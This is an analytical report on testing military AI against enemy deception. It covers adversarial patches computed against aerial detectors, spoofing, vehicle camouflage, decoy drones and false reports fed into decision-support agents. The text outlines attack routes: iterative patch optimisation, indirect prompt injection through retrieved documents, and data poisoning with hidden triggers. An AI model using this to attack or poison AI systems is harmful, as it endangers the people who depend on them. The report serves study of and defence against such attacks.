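# Enemy Deception and the Limits of Testing Military AI

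## What does a test of a military AI system establish?

Armed forces test AI systems before fielding them, as they do aircraft and missiles. Test and evaluation is the planned gathering and judging of evidence on how a system behaves, before and after it enters service. Certification is a state's formal finding that the system behaves well enough for a stated use. An AI system's behaviour depends heavily on its inputs, the images, radio signals and documents it receives. In war, an enemy controls some of those inputs and has good reason to choose ones the testers never tried.

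An experiment with photographs of aeroplanes gives an idea of how much this can matter. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), a team that included Dutch defence ministry staff, took a neural network that finds and labels objects in aerial images and tested it on aeroplanes that carried a small square patch. They measured its average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 percent and rewards a detector for finding every aeroplane without raising false alarms. The network scored 94.0 percent when the patch was random coloured noise, and 37.8 percent when it was a pattern of the same size that the team had computed to hide aeroplanes from the network. Each patch covered about 1 percent of the rectangle enclosing the aeroplane.

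A computer found the pattern by repeatedly adjusting a random patch. It pasted the patch onto the aeroplanes in a batch of photographs, turning and rescaling it each time and adding some noise. It then ran the detector and changed the patch's colours in whatever direction lowered the detector's confidence that it had found an object. It did not change the detector. After 200 passes through 2,200 images, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics card, the team tested the patch on 850 other images. Adhikari and colleagues envisaged a workflow in which the detector passes its finds to a human operator, who can reject false alarms. Aeroplanes that the detector misses never reach the operator, so this check cannot correct the error that the aeroplane's owner wants.

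The Dutch team tested these patches only digitally, though it expected physical ones to work about as well. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give reason to doubt that. They computed decals for vehicle roofs using only colours that a particular printer could reproduce, at a size that a flat panel could hold, and with only as much detail as survives when a camera looks down from altitude. Even in simulation, the decals had little effect on the four object detectors in the study: none lost more than 2.6 percentage points beyond the loss caused by a control patch of the same size. The decals had more effect on networks that label an image pixel by pixel. A trial with printed decals detected no effect, but it was so small that it could rule out only success rates above 13.3 percent, so it could not rule out the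 12.1 percent found in simulation. Among the earlier physical trials that Shrestha and colleagues review, one reports success against an overhead detector and two report that much of the effect disappears, or becomes far harder to get, outside the computer. The Dutch figures are therefore good evidence that a system can score high on one set of images and low on nearly identical ones, but poor evidence of how often a real air force could bring that about.

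### Today's systems and the stages of testing

Recognising targets is one of several military uses of AI. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) list autonomous navigation, real-time decision support and the merging of surveillance data. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine and of Israel using AI for targeting in Gaza.

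Decision-support systems, which sort intelligence, propose targets or draft plans for a human commander, have spread fast in the United States. More than 100,000 personnel now use the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, as reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A false report that enters a shared system this large can reach many more people than it could through any one of the older systems.

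The newest systems are agents, which are language models connected to memory and software tools. They choose their own sources and next steps to pursue a goal someone has given them. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched a programme of such agents called Agent Network. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. They do not select or strike targets themselves. The department promised rigorous testing throughout development and fielding.

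*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the two traditional stages of testing. Developmental testing checks whether a product and its components meet their technical specifications. For an image detector, that means scoring it on labelled photographs that were not used in its training. Operational testing then checks whether ordinary military users can carry out a mission with the whole system, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Testers keep some data from the developers, who could otherwise tune a model to it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires this for American systems.

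Testing of an aeroplane more or less ended once it had shown that it could perform all its missions. The National Academies committee thought this unworkable for AI, because a model in service is certain to meet conditions absent from its training data. AI testing therefore has a further stage, monitoring in service, in which the operator records the system's inputs and responses, watches for a decline in performance, and retrains and retests the model when one appears.

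*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses "testing" to mean producing data on behaviour under stated conditions, and "evaluation" to mean judging that data against stated criteria. The decision to field a system is separate, and usually falls to an authority outside the test organisation that also weighs military need, cost and schedule. A state that badly needs a system can therefore certify it on thin evidence, and the certificate need not reveal this to an outsider.

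### The assurance case

Moving from test results to confidence in a fielded system requires an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument linking the two. American defence researchers have taken up the idea, and Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a claims-based framework of this kind to help the Pentagon field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

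Suppose an air force wants to watch enemy airfields with a detector like the Dutch team's. It claims that the detector finds parked aircraft reliably enough for the job. Its evidence is a high score on several hundred photographs that were not used in training. It argues that images of the enemy's airfields will resemble those photographs in every respect that affects the detector. Richard and colleagues explain that such evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as the version tested, the test conditions, the points chosen for sampling, and the measure of success each match operational reality.

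Now the enemy lays a patch on each aircraft. The evidence is still sound, since anyone can rerun the test and get the same high score. The claim is unchanged, and nobody has broken into a computer. But the images from the airfield differ from the test photographs in the one respect that matters, so the score no longer indicates how the detector will perform there. The enemy has attacked the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Because the test record does not change, the air force may not find out.

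Every weapon test rests on an argument like this, since nobody fires a missile at every possible target. But engineers understand the physics of most equipment well enough to say what happens between the points they tested, and they can say much less about a trained network. The Pentagon's testing office concedes in the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include that models are sensitive to small changes in input, that some models are opaque, and that outputs depend on the training data in complicated ways. It adds that such factors make it hard to generalise from particular tests, which weakens the argument.

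Richard and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about agents: broad claims about these systems lack support, though some narrower ones could be defended. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and found that established methods depend on testers being able to specify a system's inputs in advance. An agent decides during a mission what to look up, so some of its input does not exist when the test is designed. The review used public documents and included no experiments, and classified programmes may do better than the public record suggests. It also excluded older image classifiers. An opponent makes the problem worse for both agents and image classifiers by trying to widen the gap between test and use.

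### Chance, drift and choice

An input that no tester tried can turn up in service for three quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

A military AI system that passes a test may still fail in use through bad luck, because a test set is a finite sample and some inputs on which the system fails will fall outside it. A larger sample is less likely to miss them.

A system that passed its tests may fail in use because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested it and those it meets in use. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the same Air Force study by the National Academies, gives the example of a model that does badly in the cold because it has no training data from freezing weather. Changes in the landscape, dirt on a lens or a software update to a sensor can also alter the data enough to affect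 performance. Models cannot reliably recognise that an input is unlike anything in their training. Broader data and monitoring in service both help. Engineers can also retrain a model on winter images, and the weather will not adapt to defeat the new model, as an enemy might.

An opponent may also design an input to make the system fail, which is called an adversarial input. Test statistics are much less reassuring against such inputs. If one possible pattern in a billion defeats a detector, ordinary flying will practically never produce it, so a test that misses it has little effect on the estimate of how the detector will perform in ordinary flying. But an enemy who can compute that pattern can print it and use it, however rare it is. The Dutch team searched for such a pattern by using the result of each run of the detector to make the next patch slightly more effective against it.

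Unlike luck or weather, an opponent can also react to repairs. If the defender retrains the detector on images of patched aircraft, the aircraft's owner can run the search again on the new detector, a copy of it or a similar model. An opponent who does this is an adaptive attacker, one who studies a system and its defences and changes methods until one works. Adhikari and colleagues predicted that better detectors would prompt a search for better attacks.

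How freely a real enemy can search for attacks depends on which models it can access. The National Academies committee found that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems with ordinary protections. It also warned that an attack developed on a more accessible model may carry over to the protected one. Evidence from the roof decals suggests that attacks carry over inconsistently. Secrecy about a model therefore makes the search harder, but nobody outside the enemy's laboratory knows by how much.

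### Four routes of attack

Counter-AI is military activity meant to blind, mislead or corrupt an opponent's AI systems. It can reach them by four routes.

An enemy can use paint, patches, nets and decoys to change the physical scene, so that even a sensor that works perfectly produces a misleading picture. This requires no access to any network. Russian crews may have been making a crude attempt at this when they laid tyres across parked bombers.

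An enemy can also deceive a system by spoofing, which means sending false signals that a sensor or receiver treats as real. A drone that steers by satellite navigation will compute the wrong position if a stronger false signal overpowers the true one.

An enemy can plant text in a document, message or web page that an AI system is likely to retrieve and read. The text may be false, or it may contain an indirect prompt injection, a passage that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Richard and colleagues point out that checking that incoming material has the right format does not establish that it is safe for the model to read.

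Finally, an enemy can poison the data developers use to train or update a model. In the most insidious form, the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger that the attacker chose, and the National Academies committee judged it intractable to test for all possible triggers. Poisoning also complicates the usual remedy for distribution shift, because an air force that retrains its models on fresh battlefield data learns partly from material the enemy supplied. The committee called this an inherent trade-off.

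Ordinary hacking can make several of these attacks possible, and the committee thought it the most likely route. Good computer security is therefore the first defence, though it does not prevent physical attacks such as placing a patch on a wing.

### Benign tests and red teams

Benign testing uses ordinary or naturally difficult inputs that were not chosen to cause failure, such as fog, low light or an unfamiliar type of aircraft. A red team attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The Dutch experiment contains a small version of each. The noise patch was a benign test of covering a small part of the aeroplane, and it lowered the detector's performance by 6 points compared with the untouched photographs. The computed patch was a red-team attack, and it lowered it by 62 points. A tester who had tried only the noise patch would have reported, accurately, that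 the detector performs well despite small obstructions.

Benign tests and red-team tests also support different conclusions. When a benign test draws its inputs from the conditions of actual use, its failure rate is an estimate of the failure rate in use, for as long as those conditions hold. A red team that succeeds proves that a weakness exists, but one that fails shows only that this team did not find a weakness with the time, tools and knowledge it had. How reassuring that is depends on how the team and its resources compare with the enemy's.

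The National Academies committee wanted red teams and testers to work closely together, with the red team discovering attacks and the testers checking whether the system withstands them. It acknowledged that defences built this way stop known attacks but are not effective against novel ones. Because nobody can try every possible hidden trigger that might degrade a system's performance, the committee said testers should simulate such an attack and check whether the monitor that watches the system in service detects it.

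## How do enemies deceive AI that works from sensors, and how well does it work?

Most of the public evidence about attacks on sensor-guided weapons comes from Ukraine, where each side has had years to study the other's equipment. The evidence is patchy because a reporter can photograph a painted truck but cannot find out how a drone's software labelled it, and the army that knows has good reason to keep it secret. The best before-and-after figures are for the Excalibur artillery shell, which is not an AI system. It is still a useful precedent because the accuracy American testers reported depended on one condition, which Russia later removed.

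### Jamming, spoofing and the Excalibur shell

A satellite-navigation receiver computes its position from how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel some 20,000 kilometres and are very faint when they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out. The electronic-warfare specialist Thomas Withington describes this technique, called jamming, in Business Insider's *Russia's jamming of American weapons in Ukraine* (2024) as "blasting" the receiver with noise until it loses the signal. In spoofing, the enemy transmits counterfeit signals in the same format as the real ones but with altered timing, so the receiver computes a wrong position. A jammed receiver can indicate that it has no position, but a spoofed one outputs a normal-looking position, and only a conflicting reading from another instrument on board reveals the error.

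Excalibur is an American 155-millimetre shell that steers itself with GPS and an inertial unit, which estimates the shell's movement from its accelerations. In its report for the 2014 fiscal year, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, put the shell's accuracy at better than 10 metres "in an unjammed environment". Ukrainian gunners fired it into heavy jamming. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained, more than 50 percent of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but the share fell below 10 percent over the following months. The assessors blamed Russian jamming. Ukraine's army abandoned the shell that year.

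The New York Times' *Some U.S. Weapons Stymied by Russian Jamming in Ukraine* draws on one of the Ukrainian reports and gives the same account, that Excalibur shells did well at first and got worse as Russian forces adapted. The Ukrainian researchers had data on nearly 3,000 shells from December 2022 to August 2023. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because crews fired far fewer shells towards the end of the period and observers did not see where many of them landed. Jamming is the obvious cause, but it may not be the only one. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody has explained why.

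The assessments also date a longer contest over the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. Leaked American documents had already suggested that Russian jamming was affecting it, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*. The kit surprised the Russians in February 2023, but within weeks its success rate dropped, and bombs missed by 65 feet to about three-quarters of a mile. Guidance systems more resistant to jamming arrived in May and helped for roughly two months. Russian forces then stepped up their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, though The Washington Post puts it above 60 percent for much of the year.

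Excalibur's testers knew that jamming mattered, and anyone who read "in an unjammed environment" could ask what would happen in a jammed one. A Pentagon official told the Post that the department had expected Russia to defeat some guided munitions. To write an equivalent condition for an image detector, testers would have to list everything an enemy might put on, over or beside the target, which nobody can do. Excalibur is evidence that an enemy who adapts can take away most of a weapon's performance within months, but it can't be used to estimate how far the performance of a system that works from images would fall.

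Ukrainian officials said Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile was less susceptible to jamming because it does not rely on GPS alone. It has two other navigation systems, one of which compares the terrain below with a stored map. Machine vision is attractive for a similar reason, since a camera needs no signal from a satellite or an operator. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, explains that better electronic warfare pushed developers towards drones that can operate without a radio link. This shift gave the other side a reason to try to deceive the drones' cameras.

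### Tyres and stripes

In August 2023, satellites photographed Russian Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. The base is about 300 miles from Ukraine, and Ukrainian drones had attacked it many times. Ukraine had also received cruise missiles, including Storm Shadow, whose seekers form an infrared image of the target area near the end of the flight and compare it with a stored library of target images. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, the tyres were meant to disrupt this comparison. Other observers thought they gave some physical protection against drones.

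Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, supported the first explanation in September 2024. She told a panel in Washington that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once tyres lie on its wings, and called this a "classic unclassified example". The War Zone took her remark as official confirmation, but she was describing a general weakness of computer vision. In the remarks it quotes, she names no weapon, gives no hit rate and does not explain how she knew what the Russians intended. Matching against a stored library also does not require a trained network, so the Russians may have had older technology in mind than she did.

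Moore was mainly concerned with how long it takes to fix a model. She wanted users in the field to be able to label images of the tyre-covered aircraft and have a model retrained on them immediately. If that takes six months, she argued, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and the model fails again.

Russia tried a different disguise on its Ural and KAMAZ trucks, which appeared in photographs in late May 2026 painted with bold white patterns. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, zebra-like stripes and swirling leaf shapes, that both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels. A Russian blogger said the paint was supposed to confuse the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000. At the time, Ukraine was attacking supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front,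 partly with the Hornet. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the Hornet's operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then swoops in to strike it.

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels, and that forest green and the Russian "Z" would be obvious ones to learn. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said that the painted stripes make trucks unlike the classifier's training images. This is distribution shift caused on purpose. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) attributes the weakness to models that rely on very specific features of an object and fail when those change.

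A striped truck is easier for a person to spot than a green one. Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence-technology initiative, says that a human authorises every strike. The paint can therefore help only where software selects what the human sees, because the operator may never notice a truck that the software doesn't flag. The Hornet could allow one operator to oversee several drones at once, which would leave less time to look for what the software missed.

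Paint also does little to hide a truck's heat. Branka Marijan of the Canadian peace-research institute Project Ploughshares says Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which pick up warm engines and bodies. If a drone mainly uses its thermal camera, she told Modern Ghana, the stripes offer very little protection. Tyres on a wing may work better against thermal cameras, because rubber warms and cools differently from metal and so could alter the infrared image too.

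Nobody has published evidence of whether the stripes work. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports that Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on television that they would not hinder his crews in any way, but he would probably have said so either way. One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the paint also doubted that it would affect modern algorithms, and his view carries more weight because he had no obvious motive to say so. Brave1's spokesman said only that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting. Finding out would require comparing how often drones found striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks, and Ukraine would be unwise to publish that comparison.

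Ukraine can retrain its models, but experts disagree about how much that would help. Humphreys thought retraining would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the pattern. Newdick noted that developers can train models quickly in a digital environment, and that stripes might even make trucks easier to find, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warned that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. De Cubber wanted military classifiers to stay narrow for the same reason, so that a model trained on military buses does not also flag school buses, but a narrow classifier is also easier to evade by repainting a truck.

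### Decoy drones

Russia has deceived Ukraine's air defences on a much larger scale. Since 2024 it has sent unarmed decoys alongside the Shahed, a propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead to a fixed target. The main decoys are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a small sphere that reflects radar waves back towards their source, so a light, cheap aircraft looks bigger on radar. Kyiv Post describes the Parodiya's lens as a 3D-printed reflector built into the fuselage.

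Colonel Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, said decoys made up half the drones in most attacks in February 2025, according to *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025). President Zelenskyy gave nearly the same share for one night that September, when just over 400 of the 810 drones Russia launched were Shaheds (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Zelenskyy*). In Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, Ihnat puts the share of decoys at 40 percent.

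Russia can send many decoys because they are cheap. *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, found that one Russian plant was making about 40 unarmed drones a day in late 2024 and only about 10 armed ones. ABC News gives an estimated price of $50,000 for an armed Shahed. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, puts a decoy below $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars, so a defender who shoots down a decoy with such a missile spends far more than the decoy cost. Ukraine has responded with the Sting, a $2,500 interceptor drone that is cheap enough to use against every incoming drone without first working out which are armed.

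Decoy drones are hard to tell from real ones. Ihnat said of an incoming drone that "it's just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude, and that the air force has no way to identify it in flight, according to Ukrinform. The decoys were therefore misleading radars and the people who watch them, so their record doesn't show how well an AI classifier would do. The analyst Samuel Bendett told CEPA, a think tank, that AI could eventually help to sort real drones from fakes by size, motor sound and flight pattern. Even an accurate classifier might not settle what to shoot at, because some decoys can now carry explosives. Ihnat warned that the Gerbera can, and Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (2025) described a newer drone that scouts, serves as a decoy and can carry a warhead of up to 15 kilograms.

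It is hard to isolate how much the decoys help the armed drones. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that 2 to 3 percent of all drones, including decoys, hit something in January and February 2025. In December the figure was 17.27 percent, or 28.21 percent counting only armed drones. The two December figures imply that about 61 percent of the drones were armed. The share of decoys had therefore fallen, if anything, since the previous winter, so a growing share of decoys cannot explain why so many more drones got through.

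Better recognition software also makes the deceiver's work harder. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, because advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. In his view, a decoy now has to reproduce the aircraft's signature and the pattern of activity around it. This makes decoys more expensive, which reduces their main advantage of being cheap.

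On the night of 5 January 2025, in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, Édouard Maurin pretended over the radio to be in a trench and called for help. He knew that Russian forces were listening, but not which side held the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera revealed who was there when it showed two figures leave a bunker with a third, unarmed person and start checking the position. Maurin has since founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and he argues that deception should now target the enemy's whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision.

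He sells decoys, but he admits that his evidence does not go that far. The people who responded to his call were soldiers, and he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He hypothesises that a new false signature might work the first time a system encounters it, and that a system trained on confirmed examples would then recognise it.

### Patterns computed against a model

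Soldiers misled sensors long before AI. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies, lists concealment, camouflage and decoys, which American doctrine groups together. Camouflage makes an object hard for people and machines to pick out from its surroundings. A decoy imitates something valuable, so that the enemy finds a target where there is none. The Parodiya and the bomber silhouettes that Russia painted on the tarmac at Engels are both decoys.

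A physical adversarial pattern is different because a computer derives it from a particular model, by a search like the one the Dutch team ran. The pattern acts on whatever features the network learned, so it can be conspicuous, resemble nothing, and cover only a small part of the object. It can hide a real object or create a false one. In one demonstration, researchers printed a model turtle whose surface pattern caused a network to classify it as a rifle. Tyres and stripes are conspicuous too, but nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone computed them. If they work, it is because the training images contained nothing similar.

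Computed patterns have worked far better in digital images than outdoors. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested them in both settings for *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US Department of Defense by the research organisation RAND. They trained three object detectors on overhead images and computed patches against each one with complete knowledge of the model, the best case for an attacker. When they pasted the patches into digital images, detection fell to nearly zero.

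They then printed the patches, put some on a Jeep and others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet as it drove through forest and desert. At about 100 feet, the patches still caused the detectors to identify the Jeep as two separate objects. Higher than that, the camera no longer captured the patterns clearly, and the effect disappeared. Distribution shift also caused errors without any deception. One detector, trained on satellite images of towns, often mistook the unpatched Jeep for a building.

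The gap between the Dutch patches and the printable roof decals suggests that results in digital tests depend heavily on which practical limits the designers respect. The outdoor evidence is thin on both sides, since Zhang and colleagues tested one vehicle and detectors that are now several years old, and the trial of printed roof decals was very small. Patches are also not the only threat to AI that analyses satellite images. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article on that subject, cites research on both patches and hidden triggers in networks trained on such images.

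### RAND's objection

Zhang and colleagues concluded from this trial and several other experiments that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to American forces than the academic literature implies. Some parts of their argument are stronger than others.

They argue that an attacker needs to know a great deal about the model. To find out how much, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of thing, until it labelled 73 percent of them correctly, and then attacked it with varying amounts of knowledge. An attacker with an exact copy of the network cut its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who had the training data but guessed the network's design wrongly cut it to 16 percent. One who had neither the data nor the design, and had to build a substitute from scratch, still cut it to 18 percent.

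A pattern that fools a detector on a computer must still be put on a physical object. A surveillance aircraft may fly at 25,000 feet and view the target from many miles away, and the target's owner controls neither the angle nor the zoom. The RAND team estimated that a patch would need to be at least as big as a football field, which rules out anything that moves. They also argued that a patch would have to work almost all the time. If it fooled the detector in 99 percent of video frames, at 30 frames a second the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to follow it.

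Simpler methods may also work better than adversarial attacks. The team altered recordings of speech to see what would stop software from identifying the speaker, a task that matters when intercepting enemy radio. The software was right 82 percent of the time on unaltered recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70 percent under a sophisticated adversarial attack, 56 percent with added static, and 32 percent with a reduced sampling rate. Even a 10 percent reduction in the sampling rate, which a listener would not notice, seriously reduced accuracy. The comparison was not quite fair, because the adversarial attack had been designed to fool transcription software rather than software that identifies speakers.

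A different method gave a similar result with radar. In a simulation, foot-wide metal reflectors placed on vehicles in radar images lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its score to 56 percent. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which draw attention to the vehicles they are supposed to hide.

Finally, a defender can combine sensors. A printed patch over a vehicle doesn't affect a radar or a receiver that picks up the vehicle's radio signals. To hide from all of them, an enemy has to defeat each one separately and at the same time. The team warned against settling disagreements between sensors by simple majority vote, because an unusual object can defeat several sensors at once. They preferred software that tracks each object over time and weighs new detections against that object's history.

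### How well the objection holds

RAND's case against the football-field patch is convincing for high-flying surveillance. It is weaker for a drone like the Hornet, which flies up to its target and so passes through the range at which the patches on the Jeep still had an effect. The operator has normally chosen the target by then, which limits what a pattern could achieve, but the pattern might still disrupt the final approach. Nobody has published a test of this. The side using the detector could also shrink the images before running the detector on them, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, to blur fine patterns.

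A more serious flaw is that the calculation about video frames assumes errors in different frames are independent, as the team states in a note. Successive frames show the same patch from almost the same angle in the same light, so a patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. A 99 percent success rate could then mean that the detector fails for several minutes and then works for a few seconds, which may give a vehicle enough time to cross a gap.

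If static works better than a sophisticated attack on speech software, and nets or tyres work better than a computed patch, an enemy has less reason to hire specialists in machine learning. RAND's finding therefore makes one method of attack look less likely, but it does not make a detector's test score a better guide to performance in use. If a detector was never tested on aircraft with tyres on their wings, its score does not show how well it would detect them, whether or not the enemy used a computer to choose that disguise. The study also covers only attempts to hide things. The team deliberately left out decoys and other ways to make a system detect targets that are not there, which is the kind of deception that Russia has used most.

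Retraining is the team's main response to any specific trick, and the reflector experiment shows that it can work. They estimate that a software update takes hours, but that the time needed to notice an attack varies widely and depends partly on luck. An attack that hides something is particularly hard to notice because nothing happens when it succeeds. Ukraine learned about the striped trucks from photographs that Russians posted online. A less obvious change, such as a different arrangement of nets, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

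The point about combining sensors is the strongest part of the objection, and field evidence supports it. Storm Shadow resisted jamming because it had other ways to navigate, and a thermal camera can find a truck whatever its colour. But extra sensors add expense and weight, and a $6,000 polystyrene drone is appealing because an army can afford to lose it. The systems that face the most deception may therefore have the fewest sensors to check for it.

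Lack of knowledge about the target model also hinders attackers less than the RAND team's summary suggests. In the team's own experiment, an attacker who knew nothing about the target network did only ten percentage points worse. The team cautions that CIFAR-10, the image collection used, is unusually uniform, which makes it easy to build a good substitute for the target network. The attacker could also change every pixel. Real models may be harder to imitate, and the roof decals worked poorly when transferred from one model to another. Still, much of what an attacker wants to know is public. RAND built its three detectors on a well-known design, trained two of them on public data, and observed that developers tend to converge on the same methods. If an army adapts a commercial model that anyone can download, an enemy can use the same model to develop its attack.

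An enemy can also capture and study the system itself. A Parodiya came down almost intact in a Moldovan field in November 2024, and Ukrainian military intelligence has published lists of the parts in Russian drones. A Hornet that fails to explode would give Russian engineers the same chance to examine it. Whether they could read the trained model out of its memory depends on how well its makers protected it. None of the reports on the painted trucks suggests that Russian engineers have done this.

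Capture may not be necessary. Maurin's false radio call tested how the Russians would react, and they left their bunker. A painted truck on a road that drones patrol can test the drones in the same way. Russian commanders see which trucks arrive and which burn, and they can change the paint in response. Two patterns appeared within days of each other. This search is far slower than the Dutch team's, and it means losing trucks and drivers. Nothing published shows that anyone in Russia is recording the results.

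## How can an enemy reach AI that reads documents and advises commanders?

Russia has to put something on a truck to deceive a drone's camera. Decision-support systems also take in text, including news articles and social media posts, which an enemy can write from anywhere. The public evidence on this kind of deception comes from laboratory experiments and audits of civilian chatbots. Analyst Mark Ginsberg writes in Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered this problem in its own systems.

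### Maven and Agent Network

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to spot objects of interest in drone video, which analysts had been watching for up to sixteen hours a day. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which brings many kinds of data together on one screen. In May 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief testified to a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in a matter of weeks during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Central Command also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven during that campaign, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

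Stanley treated the campaign as validation of this way of fighting and told the subcommittee that the remaining question was how to extend it to three million users. His figures measure volume and speed, and he gave no test results. A count of targets struck doesn't show how many of them were what the system took them for, and it would include any decoys that Iran had tricked the system into picking.

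Agent Network has a wider scope. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, describes it as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Agent Network builds on work by Palantir, the company behind Maven, and by Lumbra, whose software coordinates agents. The Department of War promised testing that is supposed to ensure the agents improve mission performance and meet legal and ethical obligations. Its announcement does not mention deception by an enemy or name any test the agents must pass.

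The number of agents is also growing elsewhere in the department. Stanley said that the general-purpose platform GenAI.mil had already deployed more than 60,000. An intelligence security official who does not work directly on Agent Network was enthusiastic about the opportunities but said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. Governing all of them will be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

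In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) list Russia, China and Israel among the other states adopting similar tools, and add that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. They argue that the more armed forces rely on AI to analyse large amounts of data, the more attractive it becomes to corrupt that data.

### From a false report to a commander's screen

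Suppose a state wants its opponent to believe that an air-defence battery has moved from a city to a port. The state arranges for a local news site to report the move. The opponent uses a common type of decision-support system, in which software collects documents, a search tool retrieves the relevant ones, and a language model summarises them for the staff.

Collection software copies the article along with thousands of others. A system can then check whether the site is approved, whether the file contains malicious code and whether the data has the right form. Defense Daily's *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity Is Top Priority*, an industry commentary, recommends validating data wherever it enters or leaves a system, so that commanders can be confident it has the expected formats and values. The article has a headline, a date and a real place name, so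 it passes this kind of check. Software that detects AI-generated images will not stop it either if a person wrote the text and the photograph is a real one from another year.

People have little time to consider each source. Stanley said his teams had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, an intelligence official described operators' shared picture as drawing on dozens, if not thousands, of sources and updating every 15 minutes.

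When an officer asks where the battery is, the search tool picks out the passages closest in meaning to the question. The false report ranks high because it was written to answer that question. Some systems also favour reputable sources, which helps if one has covered the subject, but the false report may be the only account in the open press of where one battery was on one night. A determined state could also produce thousands of fake articles. OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must* points out that discerning readers might dismiss many of these where an AI system would not.

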